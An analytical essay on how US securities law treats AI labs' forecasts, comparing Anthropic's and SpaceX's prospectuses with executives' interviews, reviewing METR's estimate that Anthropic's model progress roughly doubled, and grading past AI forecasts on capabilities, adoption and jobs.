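Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of the shares can sue over the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. They can sue if, when it took effect, it contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a fact needed to keep the rest from misleading them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. Buyers can sue the company, its directors, the people who signed the filing and the banks that sold the shares, without proving that anyone lied on purpose. Directors and banks can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't.

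If someone paid $83 for an Anthropic share that is worth $60 when they sue, they can claim $23, less any part of the fall that Anthropic proves had another cause. If buyers could claim the full $23 on all 980 million shares in the offering, the claims would total about $22.5 billion.

Rule 10b-5, the general fraud rule, applies to any purchase or sale of shares, including a private funding round. It is harder for investors to use because they have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also enforce the rule, without having to prove reliance or loss.

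Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win damages over a listed company's forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. This protection excludes forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering and forecasts by companies that don't yet report to the SEC. It therefore applies to Mustafa Suleyman when he speaks for Microsoft, but not to Sam Altman while OpenAI is private. It didn't cover Anthropic's prospectus, but it can cover forecasts the company's executives make now that it is listed.

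A company can still defend a forecast in its prospectus. Courts may dismiss an investor's claim if specific warnings accompanied the forecast, and in *Omnicare*, a 2015 case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can win by showing that the company didn't hold the opinion, or that it hid facts about how it had formed it. The law is therefore much harder on companies that knowingly exaggerate than on those whose incentives led them to believe their own forecasts.

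Courts also disregard vague optimism, which they call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. In 2009 a federal appeals court in New York applied this rule to JPMorgan's description of its risk management as "highly disciplined". Meta's promise of "personal superintelligence" for billions of people would probably count as puffery too, but a forecast of full automation within 18 months is more specific.

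### Why a podcast prediction is rarely caught

Suppose a founder privately expects AI to automate most office work in 2036 but says 2030 on a podcast. To sue her, an investor must have bought shares, which few people can do while the company is private. He must also show that a remark about the whole economy mattered to her company's value and that the share price fell when the truth came out. The hardest part is proving what she believed. A missed forecast would show only that she was wrong, so he would need something like an old email in which she gave the later date.

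An investor may also run out of time to sue over a forecast, because federal law bars private fraud suits more than five years after the false statement. Dario Amodei made his forecast of one to five years for entry-level office jobs in May 2025, so the deadline to sue over it falls in May 2030, the same month the forecast period ends.

A company takes more legal risk when it promises its own product by a certain date. In June 2025, shareholders sued Apple, alleging that it had misled them about how soon it could deliver a more capable version of Siri, its voice assistant.

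Rules on promoting shares before a listing can apply to interviews. Playboy published an interview with Google's founders in 2004, shortly before the company's offering, and Google responded by adding the whole interview to its prospectus. Executives can still write about AI policy while a listing is under way, as Amodei did in September 2026.

### The SEC's cases over false AI claims

The SEC brought at least six cases over false claims about AI between March 2024 and April 2025.

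| Date | Company | What it claimed | What the SEC alleged or found |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had no such system; $225,000 penalty |
| March 2024 | Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | It couldn't support the claim; $175,000 penalty |
| June 2024 | Joonko, a recruitment start-up | Its AI found job candidates for a long list of employers | Its founder lied about customers and revenue while raising at least $21 million |
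| October 2024 | Rimar Capital, an investment firm | It traded with an AI platform | The platform didn't exist as described; $310,000 in penalties |
| January 2025 | Presto Automation, a listed restaurant-technology company | Its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help; no penalty |
| April 2025 | Nate, a shopping-app start-up | Its AI completed online purchases | Contractors did the work by hand while the founder raised more than $42 million |

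The SEC could act against the founders of Joonko and Nate even though they sold shares in private companies. In all six cases, the SEC could check a claim about the present against what the company was doing. It could not have done the same with a founder's prediction that AI would handle all online shopping by 2030. A company's records can expose a lie about present capability, such as Nate's, but the labs' most contested claims are about what their models will do later.

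### Anthropic's prospectus and its executives' interviews

Anthropic's executives and its prospectus cover many of the same subjects, but the prospectus is much less specific about the future.

| Subject | Interviews and essays in 2026 | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI | Amodei: within six to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm that takes over the internet | Models may develop too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place |
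| AI that improves itself | Jack Clark: a more than 60% chance that a model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 | AI already speeds up research, and could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" |
| Economic disruption | Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs disrupted in one to five years | Disruption "similar to what has happened with previous technologies but greater in magnitude" |

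The wording on pace and safeguards comes from *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News), and the sentence on disruption comes from *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times).

The missing dates are weak evidence that the executives exaggerate in interviews, because a company with no statutory protection for its forecasts has good reason to leave out even the dates it believes. The passage on disruption, however, differs in substance from what Amodei said in January, when he argued that AI was unlike earlier inventions and that the economy might not recover from it in the same way. In the prospectus, Anthropic presents AI as a larger version of a familiar shock. That is closer to what he said in May, so he may have changed his mind before the lawyers finished the text. But he returned to a harsher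 view in June, and investors received the milder comparison.

Anthropic's prospectus makes bolder claims about current automation than Clark and Favaro made in June. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the prospectus puts Claude's share of the company's code at 90% in September and the average engineer's output in the third quarter at 45 times the 2024 level. Clark and Favaro had given figures of more than 80% and eight times. The two output figures may use different measures, since an average can be far above a typical engineer's output. A count of code is safer to put in a prospectus than a date for full automation, because Anthropic can prove it from its records.

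Anthropic also told investors, in a draft of its prospectus, that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is inherent to staying at the frontier and that new models drive its revenue. This is in tension with Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, point out that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the essay proposed an industry-wide slowdown, but the prospectus was the better guide to what Anthropic would do on its own.

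### SpaceX and OpenAI

Elon Musk's forecasts are shorter and more sweeping than Anthropic's. In November 2025 he told a US–Saudi investment forum that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years. In January 2026 he said at the World Economic Forum that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be by 2027 at the latest.

SpaceX's prospectus describes AI as an amplifier of human minds, not a substitute for them. Musk has predicted in interviews that work will become optional, which would mean AI had substituted for many minds. The gap between his interviews and the filing is larger than Anthropic's, but it may still reflect his habit of speaking loosely more than an intention to mislead investors, who had probably seen the interviews.

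OpenAI filed confidentially in June and has not published a prospectus, so nobody outside can yet compare Altman's interviews with what he would sign.

### Why a prospectus is not plain truth

A company that warns investors about a risk is harder to sue if the risk materialises, so lawyers list every risk they can think of. Anthropic's IPO filing lists 88 risk factors over 93 of its 335 pages. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose many risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). SpaceX, which also builds frontier models, spent only 38 pages on risks, so a long list partly reflects how a company wants to present itself.

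Companies rarely give probabilities for the risk factors they list. Anthropic writes in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the company might fail to keep important staff. The list doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks either is, but Evan Hubinger, one of its safety researchers, has put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling AI as mostly an ordinary engineering problem.

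The warnings can also work as advertising. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* notes that a prospectus is partly a sales pitch. A company that says its product might overwhelm human control is also saying the product is powerful. A long list of warnings can also be incomplete. Wang and Soni found that the draft called the returns on safety spending uncertain but did not give the amount spent. Anthropic had said separately that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July.

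Changes in wording between versions can be more informative than the list of risks itself. In 2023 a federal appeals court in California let shareholders pursue a case against Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as something that could happen when it already had. A company therefore needs to update a warning that something "may" happen once it has happened. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. A week later it added that it had failed to identify one in the past, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The SEC's staff may have asked for the change, since they often request fuller accounts of risk before a listing. But The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1: Most of the Blanks are Filled* (2026) cautions that not every revision comes from the regulator.

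### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

Three days after that revision, an outside group, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), published its own measurement of the acceleration. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. It runs on donations and accepts no payment from the labs, though they give it free use of their models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind the estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers spent eleven weeks on it, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They compared how fast the score rose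 before and after October 2025.

The score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave only 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

From this and the interviews, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If we take the 80% literally, Anthropic would be improving its models at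 about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where a computer can check the answer. It does not show that AI is getting better at the rest of an office worker's job at the same rate, and it does not measure adoption or displacement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that it also found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

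Anthropic gave METR access on the condition that the company could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check. He defended them in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the material was commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

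### The August report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

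The public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a year in which the company's models improve as much as they normally would in two, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the difference. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking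 that they had not.

In May, METR (2026) had already judged the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate, though it agreed with the report's conclusion that the danger from automated research was very low. Anthropic had, for example, relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their assessment, but it removed nothing and they kept their conclusions.

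### A threshold met on expected progress

In the 2 November version of its prospectus, Anthropic said that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the safety documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current models.

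These statements are compatible, because Anthropic crosses the policy's threshold if it either observes or expects a doubling. Counting expectations is sensible because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for the benchmark would tighten its safeguards too late. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to watch for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and models.

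Outsiders can't check an expectation as they can a benchmark score. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts for future models were among the material it kept METR from publishing. However, it made the claim in a registration statement rather than on a podcast, so under *Omnicare*, investors could sue if they discovered that it didn't believe the claim or had hidden facts that undermined it.

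### Which way each incentive points

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the amendment that disclosed the threshold also set a price range of $70–78 for the shares. A claim of faster progress could help sell them. If the hypothetical lab's six-year wait consists of three years for better models and three for customers to adopt them, doubling the pace of research cuts the wait to four and a half years and raises the lab's value from $911 billion to $1,128 billion.

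Other incentives push a lab to understate its pace. Crossing the threshold brings extra safety work, may alarm regulators, and shows rivals that a method is working. These incentives, or caution about an uncertain number, may explain the wording in August, when Anthropic was already preparing to go public and could have gained from publishing the higher private estimate. This counts against the idea that the company always exaggerates its progress to impress investors.

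The redactions are harder to interpret. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the published evidence. A company interested only in hype would want to publish that evidence, but Anthropic didn't need to, because investors got the headline of doubled progress from a respected independent group. Meanwhile, Anthropic's rivals learned little about how it was achieved.

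Buyers could sue Anthropic for inventing an acceleration, or for knowing that it had met the threshold and not disclosing it. Staying silent became riskier after METR wrote on 5 November that the company might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic disclosed its decision five days later, but it had talked of "imminently" meeting the threshold before METR published.

METR has some reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, because it depends on the labs for access and Amodei had named it in his September essay as a suitable outside evaluator. It also attracts people who worry about AI, who may be quicker to see acceleration. But Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the result contradicted the team's own forecasts.

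He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Lawmakers could then see the evidence missing from the public version and question executives under oath, when a knowingly false answer would be a crime.

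## How forecasts by insiders and outsiders compare with what happened

Outsiders can't yet check Anthropic's expectation of faster progress, but many older AI forecasts had reached their target dates by the end of 2026. Errors here are the forecast minus the actual result, so a negative error means the forecast was too fast for a date but too slow for a test score. For example, a date forecast that is two years too early has an error of −2 years, while a score forecast of 30% has an error of −20 points if the model scores 50%.

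The average of a forecaster's signed errors shows whether they lean early or late, but not how accurate they are. A forecaster who is three years too early on one question and three years too late on the next has an average error of zero, but is less accurate than one who is always a year too early.

Many timeline claims can't be proved wrong because they lack a date or an event that outsiders would recognise. Sam Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. That period ends in early 2030 if he meant 2,000 days and in 2038 if he meant 5,000. Even if superintelligence hasn't arrived by then, he won't have been wrong, because he said only that it might. A probability is more useful than "might", but nobody can judge one from a single event, since something with a 60% chance of happening still has a 40% chance of not happening.

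### Benjamin Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with what AI had done by October 2026. Several of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that has collected predictions from experts, the public and superforecasters since June 2025. Superforecasters have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a contest that a US intelligence research agency ran, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

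| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
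| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90bn by end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on jobs and economic growth | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd reckons that anyone who had read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

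FrontierMath shows how much the size of a forecasting error depends on when and how it is measured. In the summer of 2025, Todd forecast that the best model would solve 32% of the problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025, eight points above his 2026 forecast and at least a year early. By September 2026 they had reached 94%, 62 points above that forecast and more than three years before he expected them to solve nearly the whole test. Percentage points also understate the change, because a model that scores 32% solves about one problem for every two it fails, while one that scores 94% solves almost 16 for each failure.

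He gives two reasons for the miss. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that low scores tend to rise by a steady multiple. For example, the progress that takes a model from 2% to 4% takes a better model from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

The scorecard was made in October, when a forecast for the end of 2026 could already have proved too slow, as his 32% had, but could hardly have proved too fast. It is therefore more likely to show forecasts that were too slow. His forecast that the frontier labs would be earning $225 billion a year by December may well turn out too high, as he acknowledges.

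The questions also overlap. One unexpectedly good year for AI research would raise maths scores, coding scores and revenue together, so half a dozen forecasts that were too slow may reflect a single surprise. Executives are hard to compare with the other groups because people such as Dario Amodei usually give their forecasts in interviews, where they choose the question and the wording. Todd has a reputation to defend, since many readers accused him of falling for executives' hype when he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030.

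### Scored forecasts from 2016 to 2025

Forecasters have sometimes overestimated the pace of AI progress. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI experts estimated when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counts six estimates that were too early and six that were too late. Open Philanthropy (2023), a foundation that funds work on AI risk, cited a 2021 review of 64 settled questions that found weak signs of a bias towards expecting progress too fast.

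The pattern changed with forecasts from 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have since come due. Four were about AI, and this table shows the probability each group gave the actual result.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
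|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were unrelated, the chance of seeing all of them would be the product of their probabilities, about one in 32,000 for the superforecasters and one in 500 for the experts. But the results are closely related, because better language models raise every score. If the Olympiad result had guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the Olympiad result alone, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The true figures lie between these extremes, so both groups were badly surprised, the superforecasters more so.

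In the tournament, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Climate experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts may have done better on AI because specialists tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on, rather than because they had better information. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

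Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and two partners reviewed forecasts for 2025 that a different group of 421 people had made for them. Most of the group were social media followers or newsletter readers of the website AI Digest. They were unusually bullish, with half expecting AI to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were close on most technical tests, including FrontierMath, where the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. They were slightly too high on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repairs, with 88% against 80.9%, and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

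Their biggest error was on revenue, which they expected to reach a combined $16 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025. It reached $30.4 billion. Many of them had assumed that revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that it grew about 4.8-fold. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the true share. Enthusiasts can therefore underestimate sales and overestimate how much the public cares.

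Overconfidence was as common among people who expected rapid AI progress as among doubters. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On an example question, many chose ranges so narrow that at most half of them could be right (Carlini 2025, *Forecasting AI 2025 update*).

LEAP comes closest to a survey that separates people in industry from academics, which would help to isolate the effect of working for an AI company. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people who work in industry and policy specialists. That counts against the idea that an industry salary is enough to make someone forecast earlier dates, although few people in such a sample can have stakes like those of Anthropic's founders. The institute also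 had to correct its first report, which had presented panellists' guesses about how the panel would later judge AI's progress as ordinary forecasts.

### Company leaders' hits and misses

Executives' best-known claims include some that have failed, one that came true late, and several whose dates haven't passed.

| Claim | Type | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, late 2024: AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025 | Capability | Missed |
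| Amodei, January 2025: AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | Capability | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Altman, January 2025: the first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | Adoption | Disputed |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Adoption | About a year late at Anthropic |
| Suleyman, February 2026: AI automates most office tasks in 12 to 18 months | Capability and adoption | Open until August 2027 |
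| Amodei, May 2025: half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone in one to five years | Displacement | Open until May 2030 |

Elon Musk's record on forecasting AI capability is the weakest. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in late 2024 he predicted AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and was "100%" sure that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030. By January 2026 he had pushed the first date back at least a year, to the end of 2026 or 2027 at the latest.

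Company leaders forecast AI's progress in mathematics well. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who invests in AI companies, was one of the few people to predict AI's breakthroughs in the subject. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Within 15 months OpenAI's system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. *2025 in AI predictions* records that an X user called Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. He was too bold, but it happened only about nine months after his deadline. The AI researchers who expected it around 2054 were off by about 28 years.

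The forecast about code is easiest to check against a company's own figures. On 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, and the share reached 90% in September 2026, according to the prospectus. So even at Anthropic, reaching 90% took about 18 months instead of six at most, which is at the outer edge of Todd's rule.

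Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, and other companies were further behind. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* gives AI's share as 75% of new code at Google, about 60% at Airbnb and about half at the brokerage Robinhood. The companies count different things, such as new code, shipped code or any work in which AI helped. If he meant the whole industry, his forecast is still wrong more than a year after his deadline. Google's share was 25% in October 2024, so he predicted the direction of change much more accurately than the date.

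Anthropic's statements about how much of its code AI writes show how much the choice of measure matters. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs its coding product, put the share at "pretty much 100%", according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Krishna Rao, the finance chief, later told a podcast "90%-plus". In June the company published a lower figure for merged code, more than 80%, although The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* notes that managers put the share above 90% if they include scripts and experiments. Cherny may have been thinking mainly of his own team. Still, the figures fell as people made the claims in more careful settings, even though AI's real share was rising.

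The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) judges such claims more harshly than Todd does. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and found one correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the maths Olympiad by 2025. It marked down Musk's claim, Amodei's on code and Altman's on agents, although Altman had hedged with "may". But it selects the most prominent public predictions, which are likely to be among the boldest, and bold short-term claims come due first. This selection makes forecasters seem to overestimate the pace of AI, while Todd's October deadline has the opposite effect.

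The fourth miss on its list came from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks. In 2016, when he also worked for Google, he predicted that within about five years computers would read scans better than radiologists and hospitals would no longer need radiologists. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes two reasons he has since given for his mistake. Cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, so they still needed radiologists. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never spoke to anyone, while most radiologists do much else. Neither reason involves a financial incentive for Hinton, which suggests that not every failed insider forecast is salesmanship.

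### How much people use AI, and what they get from it

AI adoption looks fast or slow depending on whether we measure money, people or results. The labs' revenue grew faster than even enthusiasts expected. Yet only about a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), Gallup found that in the third quarter, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. Fast revenue growth is compatible with limited use if a small number of heavy users, such as software companies, account for much of the spending.

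Profits have changed less. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. The critic Marcus made a stronger claim in 2025, citing an MIT study as showing that 95% of companies that tried AI got little or no return. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the 95% referred to custom-built business tools. Trials of general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude led to working systems 40% of the time.

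AI has changed programming more than any other work, so programming offers the best test of whether more output means more finished products. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose managers had ordered them to double their output with AI. Each developer proposed twice as many code changes, and colleagues reversed no larger a share of them than before. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

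Amdahl's law, which gave Amodei his tenfold gain in May, can account for the gap. Suppose that writing code takes up 36% of the work behind a release, and design, testing and approval take up the rest. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the number of releases rises by:

1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) = 1.3

If writing code is 36% of the work, releases would rise by only 56% even if AI wrote the code instantly. For a much larger increase, developers would have to hand AI the other 64% too, which they may yet do. The 36% is the share that makes the two findings agree, and the true share probably varies between firms. But an investor who hears that Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day in the spring of 2026 as in 2024 should not assume that they produced eight times as many products.

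### Jobs

Forecasts of job displacement have the weakest record so far, although the deadlines for the boldest are still years away. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, also distinguishes predictions that AI would improve quickly, which he thinks were clearly correct, from predictions that it would transform the economy, which haven't come true yet. According to Wolfe (2026), in *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True*, the economist David Autor thinks chief executives may have softened their tone on jobs because the labour market wasn't changing as fast as they expected, or because gloom was bad for business.

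The Yale Budget Lab had found no major shift in the jobs most exposed to AI by May 2026. Young workers may be an exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records for millions of American workers and found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, perhaps because AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than experience. Peter McCrory's research at Anthropic also found slower hiring of young people.

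Other research casts doubt on AI as the cause. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* cites a study that found the trouble for coders, writers and other exposed workers began before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2022, interest rates were rising and technology companies were ending their pandemic hiring spree, and both changes would also have hit new graduates hardest.

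In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, the central-bank economists Rice and Guerrini (2026) used a language model to find earnings calls in which companies described their own use of AI. They then matched 1,296 adopters with similar non-adopters in the same sector. From the last quarter of 2022 to the end of 2025, employment grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly at the adopters. A company that would otherwise have grown from 10,000 to 10,200 employees in a year would have grown to about 10,130. The effect was largest at medium-sized companies and not detectable at the biggest.

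They interpret this as a sign that generative AI has begun to replace labour. But their figures don't clearly show a change after ChatGPT. The slowdown was 0.34 points a year before its release and 0.69 after, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Companies' descriptions of their AI use are also unreliable, as Boyuan Li's work on talk and hiring showed. And a company that was already planning to restructure may both adopt AI and hire less.

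All these studies cover a period when AI was much weaker than it was by late 2026. If businesses take a year or more to act on new abilities, evidence that the models of 2025 destroyed few jobs doesn't refute a forecast about 2029, but it does count against anyone who expected the losses to be visible by now, including, by his own account, Altman.

### Forecasters with smaller stakes, and an insider who expects a long wait

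The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind "AI 2027", has no product to sell, and it graded its own forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a July update raised the estimate to roughly 75%. Todd puts it at 70–90%. The group overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified, where it expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 and the best model reached 74.5%. It underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

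The scenario starts in April 2025 and has AI fully automating coding in early 2027 and reaching superintelligence late that year, 21 and 32 months after the start. At 65% of that pace, the two milestones would take 32 and 49 months, putting them in late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would fall in the summer of 2027 and late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power to slow, which would add some months.

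The group's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. After the February grading, it pushed its likely arrival date for AGI back to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed it down. The group's finances presumably changed little in those nine months, so new evidence is the more likely cause of the shift. But its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab, so its forecast now depends partly on what a company that sells shares to investors allowed outsiders to see.

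The group has some interests at stake too. Daniel Kokotajlo was ready to lose his OpenAI shares when he left, but OpenAI let him keep them, so he may still own some. He and his colleagues are also famous for an alarming scenario and want governments to act on it, which gives them a reason unrelated to share prices to expect fast progress.

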